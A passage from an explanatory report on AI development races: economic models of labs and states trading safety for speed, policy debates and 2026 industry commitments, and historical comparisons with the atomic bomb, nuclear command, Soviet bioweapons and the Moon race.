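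An international deal can also help its domestic supporters. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to world levels. Some officials in each government already wanted what the other side was demanding, but they probably could not have won the argument at home without foreign pressure. A Chinese promise to slow AI development could work the same way in Washington, where a common objection to slowing down is that China would carry on.

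### Why laboratories in one country race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models three laboratories in the same country during a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, but finishing sooner improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize.

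If the labs in Gan's model race, each spends half of its computing power on research and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. A common rule that maximized their joint payoff would cut research to 0.06% of computing power and extend the period to 69 months. Of the two durations, only the 69 months is a result of the model. Gan takes the 18 months and a 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs spend half of their computing power on research.

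Labs race faster than they would under a common rule for two reasons. First, they compete for the prize, and a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. If every lab finished a year earlier, nobody's odds would change, so this gain doesn't affect the choice of a rule that applies to all of them. Second, there is a hazard externality, because each lab counts the danger its speed creates for itself but ignores the danger to the other two.

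Gan measures these forces by asking how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, before the labs accept it. Under the common rule, the answer equals the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. A racing lab needs a reduction of

Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%.

N is the number of labs, r is the discount rate, κ is how much each month of head start changes the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The contest accounts for 7.5 points of the total, the hazard externality for 0.5 and discounting for 0.25.

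| | Computing power for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both forces** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Contest only** | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| **Hazard externality only** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Neither (common rule)** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest from the full race lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, about 91% of the difference between racing and the common rule. If the labs already count the harm to one another, removing the contest lowers it by only 27 points, or 39% of the difference. The order matters because the contest and the labs' disregard for harm to one another reinforce each other. A smaller prize is enough to make a lab hurry if it ignores most of the danger. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference. If full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe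 instead of 75%, that average falls to 44%.

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, the labs would spend more than half of their computing power on research even with no prize for speed, so spending that much can't be attributed to the contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the chance at 5% to 10%. He argues that the figure for his model should be higher because the model assumes a full-speed takeoff, but nobody knows how much higher.

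One careful lab achieves little in this model. If it alone adopts the 0.06% share, its rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of the improvement from a rule that binds everyone. Anthropic's postponement of a training run in November 2026 was a much smaller step, since the company planned to resume.

Openness would slow the labs more effectively. If each lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would raise the danger for every lab, including the one that did it. Both forces would disappear, and the labs would choose the same pace as under the common rule. But the model leaves out that foreign rivals could read the findings too, so publication could speed up the race abroad.

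### More firms and cheaper computing

Adding labs makes each one race harder. In Gan's example, two labs use 11% of their computing power for research, three use 50%, and four use 95%, the most they can while keeping 5% for safety. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 81% with four.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In their model, as a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, the industry moves resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a rival's catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it competed, so the firm may as well try to win. Tan's argument about rival states follows the same logic.

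The critical number also determines whether limits on computing power help. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk of catastrophe if there are fewer firms than the critical number, because they can do more safety work, but raises the risk if there are more. A government that capped computing power without first reducing the number of firms could therefore raise the risk in an industry below the critical number and lower it in one above.

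Governments can also change what computing costs, through subsidies, taxes or export controls. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance can make a system harder to keep safe, and θ measures how much harder. If developers are identical, dearer computing makes them safer only when

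θ > α/β,

where α measures how well safety improves with computing power and β does the same for performance.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer's system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Computing then becomes cheaper, and the developer buys four times as much for both safety and performance, which doubles performance. If θ is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to about 15%, because the extra safety work outweighs the extra danger. If θ is 1.5, the chance rises to about 26%.

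A subsidy for one developer can also raise or lower the risk of a disaster. A very large subsidy makes a disaster unlikely, because the other developers can no longer compete and the favoured one can concentrate on safety. A moderate subsidy may increase the risk even if it goes to a somewhat more careful developer, because its rival neglects safety to keep up. The subsidy pays for computing power, which the recipient can use for safety research or for other work.

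Jensen and colleagues checked these claims numerically on many examples but did not prove them. The result about very large subsidies also requires that the winner gain nothing from extra performance once it has won. A state that wanted the largest possible military advantage would not meet that condition.

### When a rule at home raises the risk worldwide

In the paper on agreements between countries, Gan also tests domestic rules against a foreign follower that starts six months behind and races at full speed throughout. The follower overtakes after about 14 months if the leading country adopts the research share that would be best for its labs alone, 0.06%. The leading country therefore has to consider faster rules:

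- A monthly risk ceiling makes developers slow down just enough to keep the danger in each month below a limit.
- A model lag makes researchers work with AI models that are a fixed number of months old.
- Fixed shares set research at 5% of computing power and safety at 25% for the whole takeoff period. Gan calls them "compute floors", but they slow development, since racing labs spend 50% on research.

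If the calculation leaves out the follower, the ceiling lowers the leading country's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the lag lowers it to 68%. But when the follower also races, both rules raise the worldwide chance of a catastrophe. The first three columns of the table assume that the danger ends everywhere once either country finishes. Small differences in the totals come from rounding.

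| Chance of catastrophe | Worldwide | Caused by leader | Caused by follower | Worldwide, if danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No rule** | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| **Risk ceiling** | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| **Model lag** | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| **Fixed shares** | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |

The difference comes from when each rule slows the leader. Most of the danger arises near the end of the takeoff period, so a risk ceiling has little effect early on and causes long delays late. During those delays, the leader operates very capable systems while the follower catches up and operates similar ones with less safety knowledge. Fixed shares slow the leader from the start, so much of the delay comes while its systems are still weak, and safety research has more time to accumulate before those systems become dangerous.

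The increase in risk from ceilings and lags also depends on the assumption that the first country to finish protects everyone, for example by disabling the other's programme. The first column makes this assumption, so a slow leader prolongs the time in which the follower can cause a catastrophe. Without it, in the last column, the ceiling leaves the risk at 99% and the lag lowers it slightly. Fixed shares reduce the risk in both cases, though much less if the follower remains dangerous after the leader finishes.

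In Gan's model, the follower never reacts to the leader and learns about safety only half as fast. These assumptions greatly affect the risk when the danger lasts until both finish. In a version with fixed shares and 7.7% for research, the worldwide risk is 90%. It falls to 51% if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader, and to 35% if the follower keeps its slower safety research but adopts half of the leader's progress. A government that regulates its own firms may therefore gain as much from getting its safety methods used abroad as from the regulation itself.

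### Foreign rivalry as an argument against regulation

Companies that dislike regulation can benefit from fear of a foreign rival. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country has to give up safety rules to win the AI race. In comments to the US government in March 2025, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google described a "global AI competition" that policy decisions would settle. Two months later, the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters said America would lose to China without the ban, but the ban did not become law.

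An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, also thinks racing increases lobbying for deregulation. This is one person's judgment, and the examples from 2025 show what companies and politicians said but not how much it changed policy.

Abiri argues that deregulation would not even make a country more secure. He says rivals catch up too quickly for a temporary speedup to matter, and reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He adds that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and cites research on environmental regulation that found only small effects on competitiveness. He expects that without safety rules, AI would make disinformation, biological weapons and loss of control more likely, which would harm the country that deregulated as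 well as others.

The evidence on catching up helps his case less than it seems to, because a small gap makes a lasting lead less likely but, in the basic race model, also makes both sides cut safety more. The comparison with environmental rules supports safety tests, disclosure and liability, which may delay a company only a little, but not a limit on the speed of AI development, which is meant to slow companies.

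Companies may also be right about the rivalry even if they have a selfish reason to emphasize it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that countries may have to choose between advancing their own AI and adopting safety measures that slow it, particularly if they think other countries are not adopting such measures. Jensen and colleagues note that a country may regulate too little in order to beat its rivals. A national law can stop a race between domestic firms because it binds all of them, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that stopping a race across borders is much harder.

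Gan's figures give the best available idea of how tight the constraint might be, although they come from assumed inputs. To stay ahead until it finishes, the leading country has to use at least 0.85% of its computing power for research. That minimum rules out the 0.06% that would suit its labs if they had no foreign competitor, but leaves a wide range below the 50% that racing labs choose. If safety research stays at 5%, Gan's method selects a 2.5% share, which lowers the worldwide risk from 80% to 57%. The leader's margin would be thin, since at the closest point the follower would need only about three months to catch up if the leader stopped.

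A government unwilling to give up any research speed could still regulate. Raising the safety share from 5% to 25%, with the whole increase taken from the share that serves customers, also lowers the worldwide risk to 57%, and the leader keeps its full research speed. The model leaves out the revenue companies would lose, which could reduce their investment over time. Even so, in this example the foreign rival is a reason to reject some safety rules, but not all of them.

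### What American companies agreed to in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", which Fudenberg and Koh describe as slowing AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company can gain from a rule that also restrains its competitors. Amodei's call fits that model better than a simple account in which companies always use foreign rivalry to avoid rules. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that such calls need not be purely public-spirited. A company near the front might also like a rule that kept others from overtaking it, so the call alone is not enough to establish the motive.

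On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each company promised to monitor its models, check that its controls work, bring in an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. It leaves open whether these steps should later become law.

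Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race in his model, because each lab would still gain as much from speeding up. The accord could reduce risk by increasing safety work, but only up to a point. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, it would put the rest into research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the chance would be 4%. Real companies need customers and would not spend all the rest on research, so the model probably exaggerates how much they would put into it. The model also has no measure of how well audits work.

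The accord shows that the largest American developers were willing to accept outside audits when no law required them. It is weak evidence about a limit on speed, which would probably need an act of Congress to bind every company. An agreement among the companies alone might face an antitrust challenge. Mike Johnson's objection to a moratorium is much weaker against a limit that China also accepted, but none of these events tested whether Congress would pass such a limit.

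### What China requires of its companies

China had binding national rules for AI services before the American accord. Under its 2023 regulations on generative AI, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. These rules mostly control what the public sees. The 2023 regulations exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so they do not limit how fast a laboratory can train a more capable model.

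If such rules delay the release of an AI model but not the research behind it, more of a company's progress stays hidden. In Fudenberg and Koh's race model, this makes a slower pace harder to sustain. The same problem would arise in the United States if audits delayed releases and the companies kept the results private.

Chinese regulators also face competitive pressure. The final 2023 regulations were looser than that April's draft and put more emphasis on innovation. China has also used regulation to compete directly. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that Beijing used its enforcement campaign against internet platforms to push large technology companies towards core technologies, including AI.

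China has several leading laboratories that compete with one another, so Gan's account of a domestic race could apply there too. Many of them release their models for anyone to download, which brings them somewhat closer to the open industry Gan describes. But rivals cannot learn everything a laboratory knows from its finished model, and American developers can download it as well.

Putnam argues that a dictatorship's diplomats are less able than a democracy's to claim that domestic opposition rules out a deal. Beijing might therefore have to concede more than Washington in negotiations, but be better able to deliver what it promised. Its ministries and companies would still have to carry out the agreement.

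On 25 September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI. Such talks need no ratification and do not limit how fast anyone develops AI, but they could help each government learn what the other can get accepted at home. Shared testing standards would be easier to agree on than a speed limit, since Chinese companies already undergo security assessments and the largest American developers have agreed to audits. To limit speed, both governments would have to impose new restrictions on their own companies' research, and each would need convincing evidence that the other had done the same.

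## What past races between states show

No AI race between states has finished, so the closest evidence on how governments trade safety for speed comes from older technologies. Historians and declassified records describe four cases well enough to compare with the models' predictions: the wartime atomic bomb, American control of nuclear weapons, Soviet biological weapons and the race to the Moon.

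### The atomic bomb and a rival that had fallen behind

The basic model predicts that a leader with a wide, known lead will be careful. As far as its scientists knew, the Manhattan Project (the American bomb programme) had no such lead at first. A German chemist had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Germany had a secret bomb project by 1939.

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to start a fusion reaction that would spread through the air or the sea. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts how Robert Oppenheimer took the concern to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton recalled thinking that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

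In the model's terms, Compton's enmity was tiny. A state that is sure to win unless a disaster of probability p occurs has an expected payoff of 1 − p. A state that loses without a disaster gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, so it prefers to lose only if e is smaller than p. In a 1959 interview, Compton reportedly put the highest risk he would have accepted at about three in a million, which, taken literally, puts his enmity below 0.000003. He never had to make that choice, because further calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that the reaction could not sustain itself.

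In a 1946 report quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, three of the project's scientists found that the air would always lose energy faster than the reaction released it. They still called for more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Ord objects that secrecy ruled out any external review, and that the scientists judging whether the bomb was safe wanted their country to have it. He points to the 1954 Castle Bravo test, which exploded with three times the predicted force because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not react.

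The Manhattan Project's scare over igniting the atmosphere shows that scientists in a race will check for a shared disaster when checking takes little effort. The calculations needed a few physicists and no new factories, so they are weak evidence of what the project would have done if safety had required a year's delay.

Germany's position is a better test of the prediction about leads. According to Ord, the German team showed in April 1942 that a reactor could produce more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. But the German physicists did not push for a much larger programme, and their reactor never became self-sustaining. In November 1944, American intelligence officers found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory around that time, after hearing that Germany had given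 up, but his colleagues stayed.

Work on the atomic bomb did not slow down after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the laboratory had never worked harder to speed up than it did then, and the first test came ten weeks after the surrender. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

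This counts against the prediction that a player who knows it is ahead will take more care over safety, but the United States was still at war with Japan, and officials wanted the bomb before the war ended. In the basic model, a player's only reason to finish earlier is to beat its rival. The American government had other reasons to hurry, and a state far ahead in AI might too.

The laboratory remained careless after the war ended. Harry Daghlian received a fatal dose of radiation in August 1945, and Louis Slotin received one in May 1946, both while doing experiments by hand with the same plutonium core. Slotin's screwdriver slipped while he was using it to hold a metal shell away from the core.

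Emery-Xu and colleagues see the Manhattan Project as support for another prediction, that races become more dangerous as they become more decisive. American, German and Soviet scientists published important findings on fission while the size of a workable bomb was still uncertain. By 1942, the American and British governments were much surer of success, and the United States kept more of its work secret and spent more on it. But secrecy and spending do not measure carelessness, and the project's scientists checked the risk of igniting the atmosphere in 1942, when by their account the race was already more decisive.

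The belief that Germany was a close rival also had a downside. Ord thinks racing Germany was reasonable given what the scientists knew, but that signs of the American effort slightly accelerated the German one. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to act, said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

### Readiness against safety in nuclear command

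American nuclear command is a direct test of the assumption that safety reduces performance, because a weapon that an officer can fire quickly is also easier to fire by mistake.

In May 1957, President Dwight Eisenhower approved guidelines that would let senior commanders use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) published the detailed instructions that followed. These instructions covered major attacks on American forces abroad as well as attacks on the United States, and mostly did not distinguish nuclear attacks from conventional ones. If Soviet-led forces had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

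Stafford and colleagues note Eisenhower's concern that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a war. At a meeting in 1958, he said that giving the decision to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". Over the next two years he had officials tighten the wording of the instructions, and he wanted only six or seven top commanders to read them. The commanders' authority lasted only until they could reach the president or his successor.

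So Eisenhower accepted some risk in return for speed and tried to limit the rest. Stafford and colleagues infer that he wanted to improve America's chances in a war, since a secret order could not deter the Soviet Union. But the National Security Archive, the research group that published Burr's documents, concludes from other declassified papers that presidents also meant the instructions to reduce the danger of a catastrophic nuclear exchange. If so, readiness and safety were not always opposed. The arrangement also covered thousands of nuclear weapons that the United States planned to use against Soviet bombers, according to *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), from the same group.

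Permissive action links are locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. They reduce the risk of unauthorized use, but an officer who never receives the code cannot fire. In March 1963, the U.S. National Security Council memorandum *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* put locks for weapons based in NATO countries among the government's most urgent projects. That August, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* postponed a decision on locks for the main American land-based missile until a feasibility report was ready.

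In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found that several kinds of short-range weapons still had no locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later said that the Air Force had set the Minuteman code to eight zeros and kept it until 1977. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a missile. This does not contradict Blair, because nobody had launched one in a war.

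The delays fit the prediction that organizations will resist safety measures that might slow them in a fight. Engineering problems and cost could also explain part of the delay. Better locks may also have led to some risk compensation, because they made it easier to justify keeping American weapons at allied bases.

The locks are also a test of whether a leader will share safety knowledge with a rival whose accidents could harm it. In December 1962, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described them in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. The United States asked for nothing in return, unlike the leader in Stafford and Trager's technology-sharing pact. The models predict such sharing when a disaster would harm both sides, but the United States also risked little, because the basic idea of a coded lock revealed little about how to build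 a better bomb. It is unclear how much the disclosure influenced Soviet designers. A leader would find it much harder to share an AI safety technique that also made systems more capable.

### The Sverdlovsk anthrax release

The risk of harming itself in an accident can deter a state from racing even when its rival does. The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that secrecy can remove this restraint.

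In the spring of 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that maintenance staff had failed to replace a vent filter. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), the study that traced the source, found that most victims lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the facility to the city's southern limit.

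Sources disagree about the date of the release and the number of deaths. The 1994 study gives 2 April 1979. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, gave 30 March, according to The National Interest's *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)*. Emery-Xu and colleagues give April 1982 and more than 100 deaths, but the year is certainly wrong. Wampler and Blanton count at least 68 deaths, and the newspaper Dawn gives at least 64 and perhaps dozens more. The true number may be higher than either minimum because the Soviet government hid the cause and controlled the records.

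The accident stopped anthrax production at Sverdlovsk but not the programme. According to Wampler and Blanton, the Soviet Union built a new facility at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where scientists produced a strain three times as lethal. The facility could produce an estimated 300 tons of spores in 220 days. Boris Yeltsin, then the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk, later said that the head of the KGB had passed on an order to scrap the production facilities, and that officials had moved the laboratories elsewhere instead. If he was right, even a decision near the top of the government did not restrain the agencies below it.

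Concealment helps explain why the deaths had so little effect. In the earlier example of a private accident, an expected loss of 5 outweighed a gain of 4 from racing. If the people in charge avoid nine-tenths of that loss through secrecy, they expect to lose only 0.5, so they keep racing.

When a state leaves a race, the race becomes safer only if its rival believes it has left. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and both it and the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that banned them. Yet Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists cited the danger of the United States catching up as a reason to favour performance over safety.

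Outsiders took 13 years to establish what had happened. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence analysts rejected this explanation after finding signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks in satellite images, but the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson told the US Senate in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. He changed his mind after his team visited the city in 1992 and 1993, examined autopsy slides and compared the victims' locations with the wind direction. Even then, Meselson thought that less than a gram of spores might have escaped, while American weapons experts thought the amount must have been pounds. Inspectors of secret AI projects could face similar disputes about whether an accident had happened and what kind of work had caused it.

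### The Moon race after the deaths of 1967

Accidents in the race to the Moon mostly harmed the country that had them, and the loser lost prestige but no territory. The models predict more restraint under these conditions. The stakes were still high enough for the United States to spend more than 4% of its federal budget on NASA from 1964 to 1966, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues.

On 27 January 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin contained pure oxygen and many flammable materials, and the pressure inside kept the crew from opening the hatch, which swung inward. NASA sent no astronauts into space for 20 months. It fitted a hatch that opened outward within seconds, replaced much of the flammable material and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the pad.

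Three months after the fire, Vladimir Komarov died when the parachutes of Soyuz 1 failed. Every uncrewed test flight of the spacecraft had had serious problems, but Soviet officials launched it with a cosmonaut anyway. Engineers then redesigned the parachute container and flew more uncrewed tests. The next crewed Soviet flight came 18 months after Komarov's death.

Both states slowed down after their own accidents without agreeing to, as the model of private accidents predicts. The two pauses overlapped, however, so neither country had to stop for repairs while its rival kept flying. Safety also helped performance, because a spacecraft that killed its crew could not win the race, whereas an AI developer that skipped a test might still finish first.

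Rivalry still encouraged risks after the repairs. In December 1968, NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon on the Saturn V rocket's first crewed flight, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would get there first. Soviet planners had a spacecraft that might have carried cosmonauts around the Moon earlier, but they held the crew back after an uncrewed version lost cabin pressure and crashed that November. This fits the prediction that a capable state that is behind gambles only when it badly fears losing.

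In 1961, a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber killed the trainee cosmonaut Valentin Bondarenko, and the Soviet government kept it secret until 1986. A public report might have alerted NASA to the danger in its own spacecraft, although American researchers had already experienced oxygen fires. But a fire in an American spacecraft would not have harmed the Soviet Union, so its government had no selfish reason to warn NASA.

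### Statistical studies and missing cases

Statistical studies cover many more races, but they measure whether arms races lead to war, not how carefully states handled the weapons they built. Emery-Xu and colleagues call the results mixed. Early work by Richardson and Wallace linked rapid arming to war, but Horn found in 1987 that short bursts of arming did not raise the risk. Sample found in 1997 that most arms races are associated with a higher chance of conflict, except those between bitter rivals or involving nuclear weapons.

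All four cases are races that happened, so they cannot show how often states decide not to race. Argentina and Brazil have the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note, but chose not to. A government that considers a dangerous programme and drops it may leave few records for historians to compare with these cases.

Accidents are missing from the record too. The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak became known because émigrés talked, a West German newspaper printed their reports and the Soviet Union later collapsed. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite genetic evidence that the 1977 influenza epidemic probably came from a research laboratory, but nobody has established which one. A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so the absence of one from the record is weak evidence that past races were safe.

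Finally, accidents during a race may have causes other than rivalry. The space shuttle Challenger, which Emery-Xu and colleagues mention as an example of the risks of space races, was lost in 1986, more than 16 years after Americans landed on the Moon. NASA was under pressure to keep to a launch schedule, but it had no Soviet competitor to beat. To measure how much rivalry adds to the danger, researchers would need to compare accident rates in similar programmes with and without a rival, but the bomb, the anthrax plant and the Moon rocket had few close equivalents outside a race.
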